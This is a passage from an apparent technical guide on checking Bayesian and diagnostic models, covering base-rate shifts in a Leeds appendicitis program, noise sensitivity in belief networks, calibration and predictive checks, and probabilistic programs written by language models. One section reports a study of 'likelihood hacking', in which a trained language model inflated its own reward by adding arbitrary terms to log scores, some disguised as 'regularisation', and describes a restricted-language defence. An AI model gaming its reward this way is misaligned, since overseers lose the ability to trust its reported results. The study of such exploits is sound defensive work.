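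These shares also affect how accuracy figures should be interpreted. A rule of diagnosing non-specific pain in every patient would have been right 49% of the time in 1971, 43 points less than the program. At those three later hospitals combined, it would have been right 64% of the time, about 4 points below the program's average across the whole trial. The comparison is rough because the program's figure covers a different selection of patients, but it suggests that the program's advantage over this rule shrank by more than the fall in its accuracy from 91.8% to 68.2%. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of safety, since the rule would miss every case of appendicitis.

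The studies also counted errors differently. In 1971, the group counted as failures all ten patients who had conditions outside the program's list or findings that the doctors couldn't agree on. Without them the program would have scored 94.9%. The English figure leaves out patients whose diagnosis seemed so obvious that the doctor didn't use the computer, and including them raises it to just over 70%. For doctors, Adams and colleagues counted "no diagnosis" as an error. The share of such cases fell from 14% to 2%, so some of the doctors' improvement came from naming a disease more often.

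Each of these differences in counting accounts for a few points. They can't explain a fall of more than 20 points, and they don't explain why the program beat the doctors in one country and lost to them in another. Changes in the patients and in how doctors recorded them are more likely causes, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

### The same evidence where the disease is rarer

The effect of a different mix of patients is easiest to see with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence in people with the disease divided by its probability in people without it. Suppose a set of findings has a likelihood ratio of 9, so that it multiplies the odds of the disease by 9:

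- Where half of patients have the disease, the odds go from 1 to 9, which is a probability of 90%.
- Where one patient in ten has it, the odds go from 1/9 to 1, which is a probability of 50%.

A program tuned to the first hospital would still report a 90% probability of disease for some patients at the second, but half of those patients would not have the disease.

If the base rates are the only thing that has changed, the repair is simple. Multiply each disease's old probability by its new base rate, divide by its old base rate, and rescale so that the results add up to 100%. Take a patient for whom the program reports a 60% chance of appendicitis, 35% for non-specific pain and 5% for everything else, using the base rates of 1971. Now put that patient in a hospital with 13% appendicitis and 64% non-specific pain:

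| Diagnosis | Reported | Old base rate | New base rate | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 60% | 28% | 13% | 35% |
| Non-specific pain | 35% | 49% | 64% | 58% |
| Everything else | 5% | 23% | 23% | 6% |

The most probable diagnosis changes, so a surgeon who followed the uncorrected program might operate on someone who only needed watching.

The correction assumes that the disease produces the same findings as before, which is often false when a hospital sees patients at an earlier stage. Early appendicitis may not yet cause the typical signs. If the likelihood ratio in the second hospital were 3 instead of 9, the probability would be 25%, but the program would still report 50% even with the correct base rate. A hospital can find its base rates from a few months of discharge records, but checking the likelihoods takes many more patients, especially for rarer diseases.

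Newer programs have the same problem. *Machine learning based prediction of appendicitis* (2024) reports that its models matched or surpassed emergency physicians, with the largest potential gain when no laboratory results were available. The measure was the chance that a patient with appendicitis gets a higher score than a patient without it. If only the base rate changes, that measure stays exactly the same, even when just 50% of the patients given a 90% chance of appendicitis have it.

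### Adding noise to a network

The Leeds experience suggests that inputs matter a great deal, but a well-known set of experiments seemed to show that they hardly matter. In *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996) added random noise to the probabilities in Bayesian networks for liver and bile disease. Diagnostic performance fell only modestly, even with large amounts of noise. The losses were also modest when test cases involved diseases that weren't in the network.

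The noise works on the logarithm of the odds, to base 10:

new log-odds = old log-odds + a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

Here is what one standard deviation does to a probability of 10%:

| σ | Moved down | Moved up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.6% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 26% |
| 1.0 | 1.1% | 53% |

Pradhan and colleagues used values of σ up to 3. In *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, Onisko and Druzdzel (2024) think even σ = 1 is hardly realistic. They repeated the experiment on Hepar II, a network of 70 variables covering 11 liver diseases, then extended it to seven other medical networks.

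They also found no harm with the original measure, the average probability given to the true diagnosis. On Hepar II, this average rose as they added noise. Judging by the table, this is probably because noise raises a small probability by more than it lowers it, and most of the diseases in Hepar II have small base rates. But when they looked at individual patients, they saw that noise changed which disease was most probable, so they counted how often the most probable diagnosis was correct. By that measure, noise reduced accuracy in all eight networks, although the loss was very small when σ was below about 0.2.

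An average can hide this kind of damage completely. Imagine two patients, each with two possible diagnoses:

| | Probability of the true diagnosis, patient 1 | Patient 2 | Average | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 55% | 55% | 55% | 2 of 2 |
| Network with noise | 75% | 35% | 55% | 1 of 2 |

*Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision in Probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 1996) had already given the choice of measure as one reason for its results. The second reason is that the networks' answers were often close to 0% or 100%. An error that divides the odds of a disease by 4 lowers a probability of 99.9% (odds of 1,000 to 1) only to 99.6%, but it lowers a probability of 60% to 27%. A network can therefore give nearly the right answer from inaccurate probabilities when the evidence is overwhelming, but doctors need the least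 help with those patients.

The difference between the networks may also matter. Onisko and Druzdzel note that the 1996 networks combined causes using one simple rule throughout, while only about half of Hepar II could be approximated that way. They consider this difference less important than the measure.

The researchers also tried biased noise. Exaggerated probabilities, like those overconfident experts give, did the least damage, and probabilities pulled towards the middle did the most. This supports overconfident experts less than it seems to, because the two distortions differ in size. The researchers imitated overconfidence by shrinking the smallest probability in a list and adding the difference to the largest, and underconfidence by shrinking the largest and adding the difference to the smallest. For example, with three outcomes at 60%, 35% and 5% and a shift of 0.5, the first method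 gives 63%, 35% and 2%, which keeps the order. The second gives 32%, 35% and 33%, which puts a different outcome first. Counting correct diagnoses also doesn't penalise a network for giving 99% when it should give 70%, a difference that would matter to a surgeon deciding whether to operate.

Rounding small probabilities to zero is a kind of overconfidence that does great harm even by their measure. In an earlier paper, *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, Onisko and Druzdzel rounded Hepar II's probabilities instead of adding noise. The network was right 59.5% of the time with steps of 0.01, but only 29.5% of the time with steps of 0.1, because the coarser rounding had turned 19% of its probabilities into zeros, which no evidence can correct. Replacing the zeros with tiny positive numbers brought accuracy back to 58.2%. Even when every probability was either almost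 0 or almost 1, the network was right 47.9% of the time. Someone reviewing a network's inputs should therefore look for zeros before checking whether a 30% should be 35%.

None of these experiments imitates a move to a new hospital. They add noise to each number separately, so errors in different findings partly cancel, whereas a change in patients or in doctors' habits can shift many numbers in the same direction. Suppose a diagnosis rests on ten findings, and each likelihood ratio is off by a typical factor of 1.6 (0.2 on a log10 scale). If the errors are independent, the combined odds are typically off by a factor of about 4. If all ten errors are in the same direction, the odds are off by a factor of about 100. So small random errors in a network's numbers are usually tolerable, but the experiments provide little evidence about errors that many numbers share.

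### Counting the same evidence twice

Dependent evidence produces a shared error of this kind. Suppose a disease has a base rate of 10%, and two reports each favour it with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reports are independent, the odds are 1/9 × 4 × 4 = 1.78, and the probability is 64%. If the second report copies the first, it adds no evidence, so the odds are 1/9 × 4 = 0.44, and the probability is 31%.

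Often nobody knows whether a report is a copy. Say each source reports the disease in 80% of people who have it and 20% of people who don't, and there is a chance c that the second source just repeats the first. The likelihood ratio for two positive reports is then

4 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.8] / [c + (1 − c) × 0.2]

| Chance that the second report is a copy | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the disease |
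|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 64% |
| 10% | 11.7 | 57% |
| 50% | 6 | 40% |
| 100% | 4 | 31% |

A 50% chance that one source copied the other removes almost three quarters of what the second report would have added if the sources were independent. Two false reports are rare from independent sources but common when one copies the other, so even a moderate chance of copying makes a false alarm the more likely explanation of their agreement.

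The Leeds formula risks double counting whenever two entries on the form describe nearly the same thing, such as pain on pressing the abdomen and tensing of the muscles there. An AI forecaster runs the same risk when it reads five articles that all rewrite one news agency's story. Double counting usually inflates the probability of the leading answer, so the most probable diagnosis may stay the same while its probability becomes far too high. Counting correct diagnoses would not reveal this error. The practical remedy is to trace each piece of evidence to its origin and enter each origin once. If that is impossible, the user can calculate the answer with and without the doubtful item and see whether the decision changes.

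### Asking a language model for the numbers

Someone building a model for an unfamiliar problem may have neither a survey of patients nor an expert to consult, but a language model will supply a base rate for almost anything in seconds. The 1972 question of whether estimates can replace data therefore also applies to estimates from language models.

*OpenEstimate*, a benchmark from October 2025, asked six language models to state priors on real quantities in several fields as full probability distributions. The priors were often inaccurate and overconfident. Asking for the uncertainty in a different format helped a little, while more reasoning and different prompts made little difference. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Language models have improved at forecasting events, but this doesn't show that their priors have improved, because the best forecasting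 systems search for current information, while a prior drawn from memory is formed without a search.

Overconfidence does more lasting harm than inaccuracy, because it determines how quickly data can correct the prior. For a base rate, we can express confidence as a number of imaginary patients, m. If the prior estimate is p and the hospital then finds k cases among n real patients, the updated estimate is

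(m × p + k) / (m + n)

Suppose a language model estimates that 30% of patients have appendicitis, with a 95% range of 24% to 37%. That range gives the estimate about as much weight as data from 200 patients, 60 of them with appendicitis. The hospital then finds 13 cases in its first 100 patients. The updated estimate is (60 + 13)/300, or 24%, nearly double the observed rate. If the hospital had given the 30% estimate the weight of only ten patients, which corresponds to a range of about 7% to 60%, the updated estimate would be (3 + 13)/110, or 15%.

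It is reasonable to take a central estimate from a language model and ignore its stated range if real data will follow soon. A better way to set the range is to ask the model for similar quantities whose values are known, such as published hospital base rates, and see how far off it usually is. Without this check or data to come, the estimate is only a guess, and the user should check whether the decision would change under very different values.

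### A sensitivity test

A sensitivity test starts with a decision, changes the inputs within believable limits, and checks whether the decision changes. Suppose a surgeon operates when the probability of appendicitis is above 50%, which is the right threshold if a needless operation and a delayed one are equally bad. The program uses a base rate of 28% and two findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, and reports a probability of 86%.

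The inputs most worth changing are those closest to the answer. In Hepar II, Onisko and Druzdzel found that noise did the most damage in the laboratory results and in the diseases' own probabilities. In most of the networks where they could compare the two, variables directly connected to the disease mattered more than distant ones. A good list of inputs to test therefore starts with the base rate, followed by the two or three strongest pieces of evidence, any pair of findings that might share a source, and every probability set to zero.

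How far to move each input depends on where it came from. For a base rate, use the lowest and highest figures from places that could plausibly resemble the new one, which here means 13% to 28%. For a likelihood ratio estimated from patients, the data give a range. If a of n₁ patients with the disease have the finding, and b of n₀ patients without it do, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is

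√(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₀)

With 32 of 40 and 16 of 80, the ratio is 4, the standard error of its logarithm is 0.237, and the 95% range for the ratio is 2.5 to 6.4. This range covers only sampling error at the old hospital, so the range for a new hospital should be wider.

Guessed numbers need to be tested over a wider range than numbers calculated from patient data, and even those are less exact than they look. *Estimating disease likelihood* discusses a study that compared clinicians' estimates with a single "correct" percentage, and points out that this percentage was a mean within a range of observed frequencies. A guess has that spread plus the guesser's own error. A rule of thumb is to vary a guessed probability by at least 20 percentage points in each direction. For guesses near 0% or 100%, multiplying and dividing the odds by 3 works better. This turns 10% into a range of 3.6% to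 25%.

The surgeon's case then looks like this:

| Inputs changed | Probability of appendicitis |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Base rate 13% | 71% |
| Both likelihood ratios 2.5 | 71% |
| Second finding repeats the first | 61% |
| Base rate 13% and both ratios 2.5 | 48% |
| Base rate 13% and second finding repeats the first | 37% |
| All three | 27% |

This recommendation would have passed a test that changed one input at a time, because no single change takes it below 50%. Two changes together do, and a move to a new hospital can easily cause both at once.

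Finding the base rate at which the decision would change also helps. If the findings are independent, the base rate would have to fall below 1 in 17, or 5.9%, which is lower than any figure from these trials. If the second finding repeats the first, the base rate would only have to fall below 1 in 5, or 20%. The surgeon now knows to check whether the two findings are independent.

If the recommendation for a patient flips when an input is varied within its believable range, the surgeon should not act on it alone, but should order another test or keep the patient under observation. Before adopting the program, the hospital can make the same changes to several hundred of its own past cases and count how many recommendations flip. It should not start using the program if there are more flips than its doctors have time to review, or if the recommendations depend heavily on an input for which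 nobody can give a believable range.

The hospital can also test the program more directly on past cases with known outcomes. It should reject the program if it does no better than the hospital's doctors using the same form, and should count missed emergencies separately from overall accuracy. It should write down these limits before seeing any results, or it will be tempted to adjust them. The sample must also be large enough. With 100 cases, an accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about 9 points, which would hide the 6-point gap between the Scottish doctors and the program at its best. With 500 cases, the margin is about 4 points.

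## Checking a model against data before relying on it

A hospital can test a diagnostic program by counting its correct answers on past cases. A statistical model can also be tested on the data it generates. If data simulated from the fitted model look unlike the real data, something in the model is wrong. But this comparison means little if the software has computed the wrong posterior, so a user should check the computation first.

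Suppose a hospital has counted its emergency admissions for breathing problems on 100 days. The counts have a mean of 4 and a variance of 12. An analyst fits a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a constant rate. A Poisson distribution's variance always equals its mean, so it can't fit these counts. Only some of the usual checks can detect this.

### Sampler diagnostics

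Most posteriors are too complicated to calculate exactly. The usual software explores them with Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which several chains of random steps move among the parameter values. Given enough time, each chain visits every region in proportion to its posterior probability. Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic (2025), in *RefineStat*, list the standard diagnostics for whether the chains have run well, including these:

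- R-hat compares the chains with one another. If W is the average variance within a chain and B is the variance of the chains' averages, R-hat is roughly √[(W + B)/W], which should be close to 1. Two chains that average 3.9 and 4.3 admissions a day, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, have an R-hat of 1.73, so they haven't settled on the same answer.
- The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the chains' correlated ones.
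- Divergences are points where the sampler's numerical path breaks down, usually because the posterior bends too sharply.

Sampling problems are common in models of many similar groups, such as 50 wards whose average admissions vary around a shared mean. If the spread between wards is close to zero, all 50 averages must be nearly equal, so the posterior narrows like a funnel. Sampler steps that suit the wide part are too long for the narrow part. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports one such case, with an R-hat of 1.15 and 104 divergences. The remedy is to write each ward's average as the shared mean plus the spread times a standard normal variable, and to sample that variable instead of the average. This leaves the model unchanged but usually makes it easier to sample when there is little data on each ward.

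*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) notes that R-hat can miss errors in a funnel-shaped posterior even with very long chains, that some divergence warnings are false alarms, and that neither diagnostic shows the size or direction of the error. The Poisson model would pass both diagnostics easily, since its chains would all agree on a rate of 4, give or take 0.2.

### Simulation-based calibration

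Chains can also agree on a wrong answer because of a programming mistake. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, test whether the software gives correct posteriors when the true parameter value is known:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset using that value.
3. Fit the model to the simulated data and take, say, 99 draws from the posterior.
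4. Count how many of the 99 draws are below the value from step 1.
5. Repeat hundreds of times. Every count from 0 to 99 should be equally common.

This works because, given the simulated data, the value from step 1 is a random draw from the correct posterior. If the software's draws come from the same posterior, the value is equally likely to have any rank among them. Too many very low and very high counts mean the computed posteriors are too narrow, and too many middling counts mean they are too wide.

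A single repetition can make a faulty program look better than a correct one. Talts and colleagues describe a model whose prior and measurement error both have a variance of 1. Suppose the true value is 0 and the simulated measurement is 2.1. The correct posterior has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the true value is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. A faulty program that sets both variances to 10 gives the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.2, so the true value is only half a standard deviation away.

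*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns that repeating the fit on many simulated datasets takes a lot of computation. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulated datasets for each bar of a histogram, so a histogram with 20 bars needs 400 fits. At ten minutes per fit, that takes almost three days.

The original method also fails to detect a program that ignores the data and returns the prior. The true value and the program's draws then all come from the prior, so the counts look perfect. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) fix this in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* by also ranking the parameter values by how probable they make the simulated data. The true value usually makes the data more probable than random draws from the prior do, so it ranks high too often.

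Even a perfect result shows only that the software computes the model's posterior correctly, because the procedure simulates every dataset from the model. In the hospital's case, the simulated counts would all be Poisson, and the software would handle them correctly. The procedure never uses the 100 real counts, so their variance can't affect the result.

Säilynoja and colleagues use the real data, but still to test the computation. They draw parameter values from the posterior instead of the prior, simulate further data, and refit the model to the real and simulated data together. This concentrates the test on parameter values that are plausible for the real dataset. In a model of 50 groups, it found a sampling problem that the original method missed because the problem affected only a small part of the prior. In a predator–prey model, the original method flagged a problem at parameter values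 that the real data had already ruled out.

### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. The analyst chooses a statistic, such as the variance. If the model describes 100 counts with an unknown rate, the software draws a rate from the posterior, simulates 100 counts with that rate and calculates their variance, then repeats this a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. A p-value very close to 0 or 1 is a sign of misfit.

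For n counts from a Poisson distribution with rate λ, the sample variance averages λ, and its standard deviation is approximately

√[(λ + 2λ²) / n]

With λ = 4 and n = 100, that is 0.6. The real variance of 12 is more than 13 standard deviations too high, so no simulated dataset will come near it. Suppose also that the hospital had no admissions on 11 of the days:

| Statistic | Real data | Poisson model's prediction |
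|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 4, give or take 0.3 |
| Variance | 12 | 4, give or take 0.6 |
| Days with no admissions | 11 | 2, give or take 1.4 |

One repair is to replace the Poisson model with a negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter that lets the variance exceed the mean. With a mean of 4 and a variance of 12, it predicts 11 days in 100 without admissions, which matches the data. It also gives a 7.5% chance of ten or more admissions in a day, compared with 0.8% under the Poisson model. Under the negative binomial model, a hospital with room for nine admissions a day would run out of beds about once a fortnight, rather than once every four months.

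An analyst who checked only the mean would have kept the Poisson model. The statistics checked should therefore include the one the decision depends on, here the number of days above capacity. If busy days tend to follow one another, the analyst should also check the correlation between neighbouring days, because neither distribution allows for it.

### Why the same data weaken the test

The model passes the check on the mean because the analyst used the real counts to estimate the rate. The simulated means therefore centre on the real mean whatever distribution the counts came from, so passing this check is not evidence that the model fits well. The negative binomial would pass the variance check for much the same reason, since its second parameter adjusts to the variance.

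Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, give an extreme example of a check that misses a wrong model. They fit a normal distribution to data from a Cauchy distribution, which produces such extreme values that the sample mean never settles down, however much data there is. When they check the mean, the p-value approaches 0.5, as it would if the data were normal. Other researchers had proposed rescaling these p-values so that a correct model produces every value equally often, but in this example the wrong model does too, so the rescaled p-values still don't distinguish it from a correct one.

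The remedy is a held-out check, which fits the model to part of the data and compares its predictions with the rest. Moran and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of statistics and with enough data, a correct model fails a 5% test of this kind about 5% of the time. The check also reveals overfitting. In a regression with 50 observations and 100 coefficients, a very wide prior let the model fit the noise. The model passed a check against the same data it was fitted to, but failed the held-out check.

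The hospital's analyst could fit the Poisson model to 50 days and predict the mean of the other 50. Under the model, the two means should differ by about 0.4, but because the data have a variance of 12, they typically differ by 0.7. A 5% test would therefore reject the model about 26% of the time, while checking the mean on the same days used to fit the model would almost never reject it.

Collecting more days wouldn't raise that 26%, because both differences shrink at the same rate. Li and Huggins (2022) show in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* that this can happen whenever the model matches the statistic's average. If the model assumes too much variation instead of too little, a held-out check on the mean may almost never reject it. They propose dividing the data into several parts, running a held-out check within each, and testing whether the resulting p-values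 are evenly spread. With enough data this detects the fault almost every time, though a single split works better for small datasets. A simpler solution is to check a better statistic, such as the variance. A variance of 12 in the 50 held-out days would still be nine standard deviations too high.

The choice of held-out data also matters. If neighbouring days are similar, a random split puts near-copies of the test days in the fitting data, and the model looks better than it is. Holding out the last few weeks tests a forecasting model in a way that is closer to how the hospital will use it.

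Held-out checks can also show that a wrong assumption does little harm. In *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, Dutta and Moran (2026) simulated data from hidden variables that formed two clusters, then fitted a model that assumed these variables followed a single normal distribution. Data generated using the assumed distribution failed the check. When they re-estimated that distribution from a separate part of the data and left the rest of the model unchanged, the generated data passed.

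### Held-out log score

A predictive check tests one feature of the data at a time. By contrast, the average log score on held-out data covers the whole distribution, because it falls whenever the model gives too little probability to what happens.

If the admissions follow the negative binomial distribution, that model scores −2.45 a day on average and the Poisson model −2.85. The difference of 0.40 means the negative binomial typically gives the day's count about 1.5 times as much probability. Even without a rival model, the analyst can compare the Poisson model's score with the average it would get if the counts were Poisson. That average is about −2.09, so a score of −2.85 is a warning.

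With little data, an analyst can hold out one observation at a time and score how well the model predicts it from the rest. This would normally take 100 fits for 100 daily observations, but a common shortcut needs only one. It imitates a fit without the held-out observation by giving more weight to the posterior draws that made that observation improbable. Kanda and colleagues explain that the software also reports a number, k, for each observation, and that the result is unreliable if k exceeds 0.7 for about a fifth of the observations. They use the score only for models that pass most of the sampler diagnostics, since bad draws make it meaningless.

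### A test that builds its own rival model

Predictive checks need a well-chosen statistic, and log scores are most useful with a rival model. A method first released in December 2025 needs neither. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, create the rival by mixing different parameter values of the same model. As in the formula from Bissiri and colleagues, the ordinary posterior is the distribution q that minimises

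−Σ [average of log f(yᵢ; θ) under q] + KL(q, prior)

The predictively oriented posterior instead minimises

−Σ log [average of f(yᵢ; θ) under q] + KL(q, prior)

The two formulas differ only in the order of averaging and taking the logarithm. The first computes a log score for each parameter value separately, so q concentrates on the best single value as data accumulate. The second scores the combined prediction, so q stays spread out if a mixture predicts better than any single value.

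For the hospital's counts, the ordinary posterior puts the rate at 4, give or take 0.2. But the counts have a variance of about 12, which a mixture of Poisson distributions matches if their rates average 4 with a standard deviation of 2.8 (4 + 2.8² ≈ 12). The predictively oriented posterior will therefore keep a standard deviation of roughly 2.8, however many days of data the hospital adds.

The test measures the distance between the two posteriors' predictions. To find how large a distance could arise by chance, Liu and colleagues simulate new datasets from the fitted model and compute both posteriors for each. The model fails a 5% test if the distance on the real data exceeds 95% of the simulated distances. In their simulations, the distance for wrong models was far outside the range expected by chance, although faults were harder to detect in models with many parameters.

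They also tried the idea on a harder problem, estimating the speed of seismic waves underground from 256 simulated travel times. Hundreds of refits would have taken too long, so they compared the two posteriors by eye. The posteriors looked almost identical when the model had the correct sensor positions and clearly different when it had the wrong ones. This took only about twice as much computation as the ordinary analysis.

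The test has been proved to give the right rate of false alarms only for models that are linear in their parameters, and the proof depends on a condition that nobody has yet shown to hold. The test also finds only faults that mixing can reduce. If the hospital's counts had a variance of 2 instead of 12, no mixture of Poisson distributions would help, because mixing can only add variance. The two posteriors would give similar predictions and the model would probably pass, but a simple predictive check would show that the variance of the counts was more than three standard deviations below what the model predicts.

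### Testing the checks on programs written by language models

Language models now write many probabilistic programs, and a program can run without errors even when its model is wrong. Xu and colleagues measured how often standard checks detect such errors. They wrote 20 pairs of programs, each with a correct and a faulty version, covering 14 types of error in 10 families of model. One error was using a Poisson distribution for counts that vary too much for one. Ten datasets per pair gave 200 instances. Every faulty program ran and returned finite numbers of the right shape, so all of them passed the usual unit tests.

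| Checks | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration alone | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics alone | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks alone | 56% | 0% |
| Held-out log score alone | 59% | 0% |
| Predictive checks, sampler diagnostics and simulation-based calibration | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus held-out score compared with a simple regression | 68% | 2% |
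| The same, plus held-out score compared with the best of a few standard models | 78% | 2% |
| Predictive checks, sampler diagnostics and held-out score compared with the correct program | 88% | 2% |

Simulation-based calibration flagged correct programs as often as faulty ones, as expected of a test that never uses the real data. The 88% figure requires already having the correct program, which would make the check unnecessary, so the realistic range is 62% to 78%. The 78% may be optimistic for unusual problems, because this benchmark contains textbook errors, for which a small library of standard models is likely to include the right alternative.

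Even with the correct program for comparison, the checks often missed some kinds of error. They caught only 26% of programs that used a straight line, cut off at its limits, in place of the proper curve linking the inputs to a probability or a rate. These programs often reproduced the averages and spreads that the checks examined. The checks caught 56% of programs that assumed constant volatility when it changed over time, and 80% of those that ignored differences between groups. Ignoring these differences can widen the model's predictions enough to cover the data. The false alarm rate is a minimum, since Xu and colleagues left out types of model for which the sampler fails even on the correct program.

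They then asked nine language models to write 45 programs each from neutral descriptions of a problem. Among the programs that ran, the share that were misspecified ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 47% for GPT-4o-mini, judged by comparing their held-out scores with those of a known correct program. Unit tests flagged none of the misspecified programs. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but unit tests still wouldn't reveal the rest.

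The diagnostics also helped the models to correct their programs. The feedback described the misfit in plain words, for example that the spread of the data was far outside the predicted range, without naming a solution. Here are the results for 98 misspecified programs, leaving out the weakest models:

| Feedback to the language model | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| Results of the statistical checks | 84% |
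| Review by another language model | 71% |
| A general checklist for Bayesian modelling | 63% |
| Only that the program might be wrong | 46% |
| Summary of the data, and that all unit tests passed | 46% |
| Unit test results | 36% |

Reporting that the tests passed was worse than giving no details, probably because it made the models less likely to change their programs. The same thing happened in a separate experiment with planted errors that nobody could spot from the code alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 75% of them with no details, 25% with a report that the tests had passed and 100% with the diagnostics, though each figure comes from only 12 attempts. Across all models, the diagnostics raised the repair rate from 36% to 46%. The weakest models could rarely use a correct diagnosis to improve the program.

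The gain may be smaller in practice. Xu and colleagues' procedure stops only when the held-out score is close to the correct program's score, which an ordinary user doesn't know. Repeated repairs also turn held-out data into training data, because each new version is based on the last result. A final check therefore needs a separate batch of data that played no part in the repairs.

### Programs that inflate their own scores

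Another problem with using the log score as a reward is that a program that computes its own score can inflate it. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write programs that model three coin flips. The reward was the log score that each program calculated for the flips. The probabilities of the eight possible results should add up to 1, and a program that meets this condition can't score above 0. Some programs scored 20, the cap the researchers had set.

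Most of these programs exploited a feature of the programming language PyMC that lets the modeller add any term to the log score. Suppose a program without such a term gives three heads a probability of 1/4, which is a log score of −1.39. Adding 5 raises the score to 3.61, but the "probabilities" of the eight possible sequences of three flips now add up to 148. Karwowski and colleagues call this likelihood hacking, and define it as writing a program whose probabilities for all possible data don't total 1. In some programs the extra term was named after a legitimate technique, such as "regularisation". Testing on held-out data doesn't expose the problem, because the extra term raises the score on new data as well.

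Programs of this kind appeared within five training steps in both runs. They remained a small minority, and terms like the one above appeared in about 4% of working programs. But fewer than 1% of programs contained any such exploit before training, which lasted fewer than 30 steps.

The proposed solution is a restricted language with three rules:

- A program must use each data point exactly once, as an observation, and can't use its value for anything else beforehand.
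- It can't add arbitrary terms to the score.
- It can't add two probability densities together, which would double the total.

Karwowski and colleagues proved that the probabilities in any program obeying these rules total 1. A checker for PyMC based on the same ideas rejected all 20 exploits they tried it on. They also built a stricter version of Stan, another modelling language. Of 1,163 existing Stan models, 62% needed no changes or only mechanical ones to comply, and the researchers estimate that two additions would raise this to about 80%. Under the rules, a higher expected score again means a smaller KL divergence from the truth, though the rules don't make a model accurate.

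Someone who receives a program from an AI system can check the total directly if there are only a few possible outcomes. Otherwise, calculating the score with separate code is safer than accepting the score the program reports.

### Faults that leave no trace in the data

A model can pass all of these checks and still fail in conditions that the data don't include. Suppose the negative binomial model fits all 100 days well, but wildfire smoke fills the wards with patients on 3% of days. If such days are independent, the chance that 100 days include none of them is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 100 days without smoke are just about compatible with a rate of 11 smoke days a year. Smoke usually comes in long spells, which makes 100 days without it even weaker evidence that such days are rare.

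A model can pass a test on held-out data and still fail in other settings if the held-out days come from the same hospital and season as the data used to build it. The Leeds program for abdominal pain passed such a test but later did worse than the doctors in Scotland. Data from another hospital or a later year provide a harder test, as do live forecasts once the outcomes are known. When an AI system builds a model for a single question, there may be no past data to check it against.

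More data of the same kind can't settle questions about cause either. Xu and colleagues point out that two programs with different causal structures can make identical predictions, so no predictive check can show which to use for decisions such as whether to close schools.

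## Changing the inference so that a wrong model does less harm

When a model fails a check, the best response is usually to repair it, as the hospital's analyst did by replacing the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial. Sometimes nobody knows how, or the repaired model would be too slow or complicated to use. The analyst can then keep the model and change how it learns from the data. The right change depends on the fault:

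| Fault | Change to the inference | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals for the parameters are too narrow | Give the data less weight | Needlessly wide intervals if the model was right |
| No single parameter value predicts well | Fit the combined prediction instead of the best value | Much more computation |
| A few extreme observations dominate | Limit their influence | Less precision from clean data, and real surges may count for little |
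| All the data may be slightly off in the same direction | Treat the data as only approximately right | Someone has to guess the size of the error |
| A simulator can't reproduce some feature of the data | Drop that feature or add a correction for it | Loss of whatever the feature could have revealed |

### Giving the data less weight

A fractional posterior raises the likelihood to a power w, called the learning rate:

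posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^w

Setting w to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 ignores the data. With w = ½, 100 observations count for as much as 50 normally would.

In the earlier interval example, a normal model assumed a standard deviation of 1 when the truth was 2, and its 95% intervals contained the true mean only 67% of the time. If n observations have an average of x̄, the likelihood raised to the power w is proportional to

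exp[−wn(θ − x̄)² / 2]

With a flat prior, this is a normal posterior with variance 1/(wn). The sample mean's true variance is 4/n, so the two are equal when w = ¼. With 100 observations, this value of w widens the interval from ±0.196 to ±0.392 and raises its coverage to 95%. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, give the general rule for this example: the best w is the assumed variance divided by the true variance.

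The repair works for the mean but barely improves forecasts. The 95% interval for the next observation still contains that observation only about 68% of the time. To learn how bad next week could be, a hospital should estimate the standard deviation instead.

### Ways of setting the learning rate

In practice nobody knows the true standard deviation, so w has to come from the data. Wu and Martin compared four methods:

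- **SafeBayes** tries many values of w. For each one, it goes through the data in order, computes the fractional posterior from the observations so far, and finds the average log score that parameter values drawn from this posterior get on the next observation. It keeps the w with the best total.
- **Coverage matching** creates imitation datasets by drawing from the real observations with replacement, which statisticians call bootstrapping. It computes a 95% region from each and adjusts w until 95% of the regions contain the estimate from the original data.
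- **Bootstrap matching** reweights the observations at random many times, re-estimates the parameters each time, and picks the w that gives the posterior the same overall spread as these estimates.
- **Information matching** picks the w at which the data are expected to teach as much as they would if the model were right.

On the normal example, all four methods worked when the assumed standard deviation was slightly wrong. When it was badly wrong, only coverage matching and bootstrap matching kept coverage at 95%.

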